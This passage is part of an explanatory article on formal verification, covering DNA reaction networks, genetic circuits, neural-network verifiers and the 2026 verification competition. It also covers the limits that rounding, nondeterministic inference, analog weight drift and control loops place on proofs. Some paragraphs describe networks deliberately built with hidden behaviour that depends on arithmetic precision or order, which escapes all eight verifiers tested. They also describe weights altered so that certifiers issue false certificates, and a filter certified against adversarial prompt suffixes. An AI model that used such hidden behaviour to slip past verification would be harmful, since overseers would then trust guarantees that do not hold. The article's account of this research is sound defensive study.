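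With one copy of each gate, the probability of this outcome was exactly 0.5, because the right and wrong reactions had equal rates and neither could be undone. Luca Cardelli, who co-wrote the study, had already traced the fault by hand, but PRISM found it automatically. Giving each gate its own sequence fixed the fault, and PRISM confirmed that the corrected pair could end only in the intended state. This result relies on the model's assumption that different sequences do not interact.

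Lakin and colleagues also designed a DNA version of the approximate majority network. Starting with two X and one Y, X won with probability 74.7%, close to the 75% for the four ideal reactions. With five X and one Y, the probability rose to 96.7%. PRISM could not handle more than 10 starting molecules, even after they simplified the model by holding the supply of helper strands constant, whereas a microlitre of solution at one nanomole per litre contains about 600 million molecules of each kind.

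### Proofs for any number of molecules

Shin, Thachuk and Winfree (2014), in *Verifying Chemical Reaction Network Implementations*, removed the limit on the number of molecules by leaving out the rates. They ask whether a detailed network, with all its intermediate steps, can do exactly what a simpler target network can do. One of their faulty examples shows why this is hard to check by eye. The target has two reactions, A + B → C + D and A + C → C + C. The detailed network carries out the first in reversible steps that release C before D. Starting with two A and one B, it can do the following:

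1. One A combines with the B and releases a C, but the step that would release D has not happened yet.
2. The C converts the other A into a second C.
3. One C goes back into the unfinished reaction, which reverses and returns the original A and B.

The mixture now contains one A, one B and one C. The target network cannot reach this state, because it can make its first C only by using up the B and producing a D.

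Shin and colleagues' program searches for pathways that cannot be split into smaller complete ones, and lists the overall effect of each. If that list matches the target reactions, and the network can always complete any pathway it has started, the design is proved correct for every starting number of molecules. The program took 4 seconds to verify a DNA design with 394 reactions and 387 kinds of molecule, meant to implement a target with 20 reactions. It had not finished checking some other designs after an hour.

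The fast cases had a structure that most published DNA designs share, in which each reaction uses at most one active intermediate and produces at most one. Intermediates therefore never react with each other, so the program can follow them one at a time. The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction lacks this structure. For example, one of its intermediates, bromous acid, reacts with itself.

Chen and Huang's Lean proofs also cover theorems about whole classes of networks. AI models wrote most of the roughly 768,000 lines, and the work exposed a gap in a published proof about networks that compute a number as a fraction of their molecules. The proof assumed that the computed value always stays between 0 and 1, but a value that approaches 0.9 from above can start out above 1. Chen and Huang added a variable *y* that follows the original output *x* according to

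$$\frac{dy}{dt}=(x-y)(U-y),$$

where *U* lies between the target and 1. As *y* approaches *U*, its rate of change falls to zero, so it never passes *U*. The repaired theorem applies to more networks than the published one did.

### Logic gates in living cells

Engineers have also built logic from genes, where one gene's protein switches another gene off. *Genetic circuit design automation* (2016) describes Cello, a program that takes a circuit written in Verilog, a standard chip-design language, and produces a DNA sequence for the bacterium *E. coli*. Cello's developers built 60 of its designs without further adjustment, and 45 gave the right output for every combination of inputs. Across all 60 circuits, 92% of the outputs were right. If each circuit had eight input combinations and errors were spread evenly at random, only about half of the circuits would have been completely right, so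 the errors probably tended to occur together in the same circuits.

The gates need compatible thresholds, like the voltage ranges of electronic gates. *Dynamics of genetic circuits in Pseudomonas protegens* describes an attempt to connect two inverters in a different bacterium. The first inverter's output had to be at least 0.5 units when on and at most 0.1 when off to switch the second one reliably. Only three candidate gates met these requirements. Cello's gates also needed insulation from neighbouring DNA to behave the same way in every circuit.

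A correct output does not show that every gate works. *Genetic circuit characterization by inferring RNA polymerase movement and ribosome usage* measured the parts inside a seven-gate Cello circuit that gave the right answer for all eight input combinations. One gate had failed completely and several other parts did not behave as designed, but the errors did not reach the output. The test covered all of the circuit's logic under those conditions, but it did not show that the failed gate would work in another design.

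Larger gene circuits still depend heavily on experiment. *Opportunities for artificial intelligence and synthetic biology in designing living drug delivery* (2026) notes that models based on first principles work for simple circuits but do not scale to many components. One recent alternative is CLASSIC, a method that tests complex DNA circuits in human cells on a large scale and uses AI to guide the design of new ones (Rice University, *Scientists demonstrate first-time use of AI for genetic circuit design*).

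In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2025) built a DNA system that learns from examples to classify 100-bit patterns. According to *A profile in courage*, it contains about 1,200 different pieces of DNA, and its gates are designed not to interfere with one another. Cherry and Qian trained the same set of molecules to recognise different sets of patterns, including handwritten digits. Experiments can test only a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible patterns, and the system's behaviour also depends on the examples it has seen.

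## How are neural networks verified, and how far does it reach?

In some ways a neural network is well suited to proof. It runs on digital hardware, its developers know every number in it, and one pass through it is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions. Nobody has to measure a reaction rate or fit a turbulence model. But training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, so engineers have no design rule, like the counter's, that would make the network correct.

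### Known bits, real numbers

Most verifiers treat a neural network's inputs and outputs as real numbers and ignore rounding, because translating the arithmetic into logic gates for a satisfiability solver, as engineers do for a chip, would take too many gates. The image classifier VGG-16, for example, does about 15 billion multiplications per picture, and each takes thousands of gates. Many networks alternate linear steps with the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output of such a network is a function made of flat pieces, and linear algebra can handle each piece.

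The properties people want also concern whole regions of inputs. Ideally, we would prove that a classifier recognises every picture of a stop sign, but nobody can specify which arrays of pixels those are. The usual substitute is *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to one given input leave the answer the same. If the network gives each class *j* a score $f_j$, and the input $x_0$ belongs to class *c*, the property is

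$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad\text{for all } j \ne c \text{ and all } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

A small colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. If each value can move one level up or down, there are up to 3^3072 pictures to check, or about 10^1465. If the values are treated as real numbers, all these pictures lie within a single box.

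A classifier that gives more than one answer cannot be robust at every input, because some inputs lie on the boundary between answers. A definition of *global* robustness must therefore exempt some inputs, such as those the network classifies with low confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts the zonotopes used in reachable-set tools to this problem.

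For a controller, a safety property usually limits what the network may do in a range of situations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the standard example, a set of 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units and five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. One of the ten properties is that the network must not advise that the way is clear if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

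### A network with two hidden units

Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose that *y* must never exceed 2.5.

Interval arithmetic gives the quickest bound. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2, and *y* is at most 4. This is too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two expressions as independent. They can't both reach 2 at once, since the first does so only if $x_2$ is 1 and the second only if $x_2$ is −1.

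A *linear relaxation* keeps track of this. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the ReLU's graph lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Here the line is *z*/2 + 1. Using it for both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1 = x_1+2 \le 3.$$

This time $x_2$ cancels, but 3 is still above 2.5.

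The exact answer comes from splitting each unit into two cases, "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Within each combination the network is linear:

| First unit | Second unit | *y* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| on | off | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| off | on | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So *y* never exceeds 2, a value it reaches whenever $x_1$ is 1.

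A verifier rarely needs to check every case. *Branch and bound* splits one unit into its on and off cases, computes a bound for each, and splits again only where the bound is too loose. If the first unit is off, relaxing the second gives a bound of 2, which proves the property for that case. If the first unit is on, the relaxation still gives 3, so the verifier splits the second unit and gets 2 both times. It has then proved the property with three cases instead of four. If the limit were 1.9, the search would find a counterexample, such as $x_1$ = 1 and $x_2$ = 0.

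In a deep network, the verifier carries linear bounds from layer to layer, a method called *bound propagation*. A unit that stays on, or stays off, for every allowed input needs no approximation, so only the remaining units loosen the bound. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. When it splits the problem into cases where a unit is on or off, it builds those choices into the bounds. These calculations run well on graphics processors (GPUs), but GPU memory limits the size of the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two techniques that AI developers use to spread large models over several GPUs.

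### Why no method is always fast

A network with 300 units has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed violation can be checked quickly, and that the problem is as hard as any other whose solutions can be checked quickly, including satisfiability.

The second part follows from building a logical formula into a network. Give each logical variable an input between 0 and 1, and add up two kinds of term:

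- For a condition such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", add $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-p-q)$. When the variables are 0 or 1, this is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.
- For each variable *p*, add $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)$. This is 0 if *p* is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The total is never negative, and it can be 0 only if some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the total stays above 0 would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. To catch verifiers that give wrong answers, the competition includes 100 networks built on this idea from random formulas. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four of the 13 tools gave correct answers for all 100 networks.

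As with chips, a worst-case result is a poor guide to typical problems. How well verification works in practice depends on whether the networks people train have a structure that verifiers can use.

### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

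The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. These were the top four tools:

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN comes from a group led by the University of Illinois and builds on years of research. Its closest rival, Vibecheck, is the work of two people at Stony Brook University, who had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. The organisers penalised none of its answers. A deliberately minimal entrant called SuperSimple, which propagates bounds but never branches, managed only 544 proofs.

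The size of a network turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
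| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties allow changes to as little as one pixel or as much as the whole photograph. When only a few pixels change, most hidden units cannot switch on or off, so a verifier has little to approximate. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks had removed images that a simple method could verify, so the shares for these benchmarks do not apply to images in general.

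One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is doubtful. ACT came tenth overall, solved a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems, and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The proposers had discarded transformer problems with counterexamples that an attack could find, so showing that a proof was false would require a counterexample those attacks had missed. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

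Some benchmarks test more than robustness. In one, a network serves as a barrier certificate for a control system, and the verifier must show that the network meets the certificate's conditions at every state in a bounded region. Finding a suitable function is the hard part of the method, and training does this. The best tools proved six of 12 such certificates correct and refuted the other six.

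*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also won that year. Between the two competitions, its share of solved problems rose from 64.5% to 80% on CIFAR-100 and from 85% to 92% on a small object detector, but went from 62.5% to 61.5% on the vision transformers. Small differences mean little because the test images can change from year to year, but the results show no sign of progress on transformers like that on more conventional image networks.

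### Training networks to be verifiable

Two networks can behave similarly but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ has the same maximum as the two-unit example, and interval arithmetic computes it exactly. One competition benchmark uses a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

Developers can make verification easier by including it in training. *Certified training* computes a bound on the worst output over a small box around each training example and adjusts the weights to improve both that bound and ordinary accuracy. Singh et al. (2025) describe how the analyses used to check a finished network can also guide its training.

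The price is accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each:

| Pictures | Allowed change per value | Correct | Proved correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Guarding against pixel changes of 8/255, which are barely visible, lowers that accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

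Even on these networks, a verifier can fail to reach an answer. On a wider version of the first one, α,β-CROWN reached no answer for 14% of the images after 1,000 seconds each. The 2026 competition included 60 problems from such networks, 18 of which had already timed out in this way. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, its lowest share apart from the transformers.

### Guarantees from random noise

For networks too large for these methods, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to get a guarantee by sampling. *Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the answer A to a noisy copy with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, the smoothed answer stays A for every input within a straight-line distance

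$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A normal variable has probability *p* of falling below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from picturing the noisy copies as a cloud that is centred on the input and moves with it. If a flat boundary separates answer A from another answer, and 90% of the cloud lies on the A side, the cloud's centre is 1.28σ from the boundary. The input must then move at least that far, straight towards the boundary, before half the cloud has crossed and A loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of answers with the same 90% share for A lets a shorter move do this.

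The method only uses the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size, but its guarantee is statistical. If the network answers A for all of 100,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99993. That gives a radius of 1.9 for σ = 0.5, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to 2.2. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the method is useful only if the original network is accurate on noisy pictures.

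Distances in high dimensions can mislead because they combine small changes to many values. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally, a radius of 0.64 allows each value to change by about three brightness levels. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius allows less than half a level.

Guarantees based on sampling can look like proofs in a results table. In 2025 a tool called NNV marked 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. Under a slightly more tolerant rule for counterexamples, 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. This may be because one of NNV's methods, according to its developers, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

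### Proofs from a network's internals

Branch and bound uses a network's weights but no information about what the network has learned. Someone who understood how the network works might be able to verify it with far less computation, just as one invariant made a 317-year search unnecessary for the 64-bit counter.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how well tiny transformers perform when trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million lists, few enough to test them all. With ten numbers there are about 10^18, which is too many. These networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore bound how much the smaller numbers could interfere, while considering only a few numbers at a time instead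 of whole lists.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs relied on more understanding of how the network works and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, though a more faithful account of how it works raised the guarantee. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights that followed no pattern. A proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

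Nobody has such a complete account of a language model. Researchers often study part of a model through a stand-in, a simpler network trained to imitate that part using features people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verification to examine how far a stand-in can differ from the part it imitates. They combined the two into a single network that outputs the difference between them, then bounded that output over a region around a sentence's internal representation.

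For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the guaranteed bounds were loosest in the later layers. The verifier was only part of the reason, because attacks also found larger real differences there. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds cut its guaranteed error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym, so no verifier could prove it robust in those cases.

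### Transformers and language models

Almost all large language models are transformers, and their main component, *attention*, is hard to bound. For each word, attention compares a list of numbers with similar lists for the other words by multiplying them in pairs and adding up the products. It uses the totals to compute a weighted average of information from the other words. The verifier has to multiply two uncertain numbers in attention, whereas in most other layers it multiplies an uncertain number by a known weight.

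For instance, if *a* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, two of the best linear upper bounds on *ab* are 1 + *a* − *b* and 1 − *a* + *b*. When *a* and *b* are both 0, each bound gives 1, but the product is 0. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, and which works best depends on the rest of the network. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. The remaining errors pass into the next layer, which multiplies uncertain numbers again.

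By late 2026, researchers had applied formal methods to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the behaviour of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The first layer takes about a second per sample. The paper tests 480 queries from five text samples at each size of disturbance. It also bounds attention in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a larger version.

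Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They checked each layer on a region around sampled internal states, because bounds carried all the way from the input became too loose. They propose an assume-guarantee argument to connect the layers, in which each block's outputs must stay inside the region that the next block's proof assumes. For one layer of GPT-2, the region they could verify was five times too small.

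The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by verifying much less. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover the small network for inputs within a box that contains a set of known rewordings. They don't cover the language model, which could map a new rewording to a point outside the box.

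Text also has no natural equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers properties of all texts up to a given length. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. The paper recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as a formal grammar, and argues against limiting the model's Lipschitz constant instead. Bounds on the layers multiply, so 12 layers with a limit of 2 each guarantee only an overall limit of 4,096, and tight limits keep attention from focusing sharply on one word.

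Another approach provides a guarantee about a safety filter around the model. Kumar and colleagues' *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024) erases parts of a request and runs the filter on the request and every shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request on its own, an attacker cannot hide it by adding up to 20 tokens at the end, because one of the 21 versions checked is the harmful request without the added tokens. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly, reaching about 79 million for a 100-token request with up to five insertions.

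The largest language models with public weights have more than a trillion parameters, over 8,000 times as many as the GPT-2 in these experiments. The VGG-16 result shows that size alone need not prevent a proof, so faster hardware and tighter bounds may close part of that gap. But robustness to synonyms in one sentence is much narrower than the requirement that a chatbot never help anyone build a weapon. That requirement covers every conversation the chatbot could have, and nobody has written it as a formula that a verifier could check.

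## Does a proof about a network hold for the system that runs and acts?

The proofs in the verification competition apply to networks as functions of real numbers, but deployed networks use rounded arithmetic. They usually run on shared servers and occasionally on analog chips, and some steer vehicles or advise people. Each of these conditions can invalidate a guarantee in a different way.

### Rounding

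Computers usually store real numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller, but a large network adds up millions of rounded products.

Suppose a classifier scores the right answer 2 points above the runner-up. If that lead can shrink by at most 6 points per unit of change in the input, a change of size 0.3 removes at most 1.8 points and the answer stays the same. Rounding can break this guarantee only if it shifts the lead by more than the remaining 0.2 points.

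*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) looked for such failures in three image classifiers. The program that certified them uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray found false certificates for all three, but only when the allowed change was between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the standard sizes, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary images found none.

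But the exact certifier doesn't account for rounding, and someone who controls the weights can exploit that. Murray altered one classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a million-fold while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard size, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On another altered classifier, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

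Murray's remedy is to demand a larger lead. If *m* is the lead, *L* its Lipschitz constant and ε the allowed change, the new check is

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where *E* bounds the effect of rounding at every input in the allowed region. Raising *L* instead would not work, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and the check certifies falls only from 95.4% to 95.2%. For CIFAR-10 it falls from 36.0% to 17.0%, although measurements from a more precise run of the network bring it back to 27.5%. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing.

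Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this keeps a proof about the exact function valid, but the deployed program may compute something else, depending on its precision and the order in which it adds numbers. They prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if it uses the same precision and order as the program, but can miss it if the order is unknown.

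To test this, Szász and colleagues built image classifiers with hidden behaviour that depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. All eight verifiers missed two of the four kinds they tried. One of those two was never triggered in any computing environment they tested, so it was only a potential failure. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest supplier could build one.

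### When is a counterexample real?

To settle disputes about rounding, earlier competition rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the two-unit network from the previous section never exceeds 2, so a proof that it stays below 2.00005 is valid. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that gives exactly 2 would also have counted as a counterexample to that claim.

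For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output broke the limit, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof received a penalty. If the output fell short of breaking the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earned full points, but no other tool lost any.

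The reference program also rounds, so very close cases may give different results on another machine. The rule makes the scoring repeatable, but most of the tools prove statements about exact arithmetic, while the scoring uses rounded arithmetic to check whether they were wrong.

### The same prompt, different answers

Language models choose each token from a list of probabilities. At a *temperature* of zero they always take the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight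 said "New York City".

The order of the additions changes because a server processes requests in batches of varying size. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each list between several cores and combine their totals. People often attribute the changing order to cores finishing at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bit-for-bit identical.

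If every result is rounded to three significant digits, one core adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000. Two cores that add two numbers each get 1,000 and 8, which sum to 1,010 after rounding. The batch size can change how a server splits up its sums, and it depends on how many other people are using the server. Their traffic can therefore change someone's answer even though the server itself is deterministic.

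Such differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one system, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In a 16-bit format, the score of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. Its answers to the same problem typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic both figures were zero. The scores of models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points, partly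 because shorter answers have fewer chances to diverge. If the top two candidates were close enough to flip at one token in 1,000, a 500-token answer would change 39% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost always.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by writing GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The lab measured a job taking 42 seconds with these routines, up from 26. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them with a fixed order of additions and redoing any that differ, so that the extra computation is done only for users who need repeatable answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines further training that would widen the gap between the scores of the top two tokens.

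A fixed order of operations makes a network's answers repeatable, though they can still be wrong. It also gives verifiers a single function to analyse and meets the condition under which Szász and colleagues showed that interval arithmetic is sound.

### Is that chaos?

Ordinary text generation is sensitive to tiny differences, but it fits the strict definition of chaos poorly. One pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, so a difference cannot grow indefinitely. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that small disturbances in the early layers either die out or grow rapidly. Choosing a token then discards most of any difference too small to change the choice, although traces remain in the intermediate results that the model stores and reuses. If the choice does change, a rounding error has become a different word. This is more like a flip-flop settling into one of its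 two states than two Lorenz trajectories gradually separating.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) nevertheless reports signs of chaos, including from Lyapunov exponents, in the internal states of models that reason step by step. The clearest case comes from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), which feeds a model's output back as continuous numbers instead of chosen tokens. In a model with half a billion parameters, changing only the batching introduced small rounding differences. These grew past 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic runs, at about the step predicted from their Lyapunov exponents, but stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 runs that settled into a repeating cycle.

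### Weights that drift

On an analog AI chip, the stored weights can change. *In-memory* chips hold each weight as the conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage to the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply a list of inputs by thousands of weights at once, without moving the weights between memory and processor.

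The programmed conductance is never exactly right, it fluctuates each time the chip reads it, and in some materials it drifts. In *phase-change memory*, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of glassy material, the conductance roughly follows

$$G(t) = G_0\,(t/t_0)^{-\nu}.$$

With ν = 0.05, a device measured one minute after programming loses about 30% of its conductance in a day and 48% in a year. If every device drifted equally, multiplying all the outputs by one number would correct the loss. But if ν is 0.04 in one device and 0.06 in another, two weights that started equal differ by 30% after a year.

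A verifier can handle bounded errors by giving each weight a range. If every weight in both layers of the two-unit network may be off by up to 5%, the highest possible output rises from 2 to 2.31, which is still within the limit of 2.5. With errors of up to 10%, it rises to 2.64 and the guarantee fails. The guarantee therefore lasts only until the weights drift too far, and then someone has to measure or reprogram them.

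Random noise has no firm limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a chip with 10 million weights will have about six that are wrong by more than five standard deviations. Allowing six standard deviations covers every weight on about 98% of such chips, but makes the ranges wide. The verifier must also allow for the errors combining in the worst way. In a sum of 1,000 terms, errors of 0.01 each could add up to 10, although independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.3.

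Published measurements mostly concern accuracy. In 2020, IBM researchers trained an image classifier to tolerate noise and stored its 361,722 weights in phase-change devices. With a correction for drift, its accuracy stayed above 93.5% for a day. In 2025, an IBM-led team adapted language models with up to 3.8 billion parameters to simulated analog noise, and the models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. These results suggest that analog chips can be useful, but individual answers can change while average accuracy stays steady, so the results do not show that a robustness certificate for a particular image still holds.

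Logic gates remove small errors because only voltages near 0 and 1 are valid, but a weight that may take any value has no valid level to return to. In another 2025 experiment, a Peking University team solved 16-by-16 matrix problems on resistive memory chips to about 24 bits of precision. The precision came partly from limiting each cell to one of eight discrete levels, and repeated corrections removed most of the remaining error.

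### A network in a loop

Even if the chip runs the network perfectly, a proof that the network never advises "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead does not show that the two aircraft will miss each other. To prove that, a tool has to analyze the whole loop, in which the network outputs an advisory, the aircraft move, and the network outputs another advisory based on their new positions.

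One benchmark in the ARCH competition, VCAS, models vertical collision avoidance. Every second, a network receives the relative altitude of the two aircraft, its own aircraft's climb rate and the time left until they are close horizontally. It picks one of nine advisories, such as a climb or a descent, and that advisory determines which network is used the next second. The specification requires the aircraft to stay at least 100 feet apart vertically.

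A reachable-set tool has to bound the network's scores over the whole current range of altitudes and climb rates for each second. If that range includes states that lead to different advisories, the tool has to follow each advisory separately. Three possible advisories a second would produce 59,049 cases after ten seconds. Merging cases reduces the computation but adds states the aircraft cannot reach.

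Over-approximation can also grow when there is only one case. Take a made-up network that steers an aircraft back to its assigned altitude. If *x* is the altitude error in feet, the network orders the correction

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which is just −*x*. The aircraft carries out half of the correction each second, so the error changes from *x* to *x* + *N*(*x*)/2 and halves every time. Suppose that it starts between −100 and 100 feet:

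| Method | Largest error after 1 second | Largest error after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 50 feet | 0.1 feet |
| Linear bounds on each ReLU | 75 feet | 5.6 feet |
| Separate ranges for error and correction | 150 feet | 5,767 feet |

The third method bounds the network's output exactly, since the correction can be anything from −100 to 100 feet. It fails because it leaves out the fact that the correction is downward when the aircraft is too high. The second method keeps most of this relationship between altitude and correction by bounding each ReLU between two sloping lines. Splitting the range at zero, where both units switch, gives the exact answer.

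The second method also proves safety for all time by analyzing a single step. It shows that any error of at most 100 feet becomes at most 75 feet, so the range from −100 to 100 feet is an invariant. Finding an invariant this simple is much harder for realistic networks.

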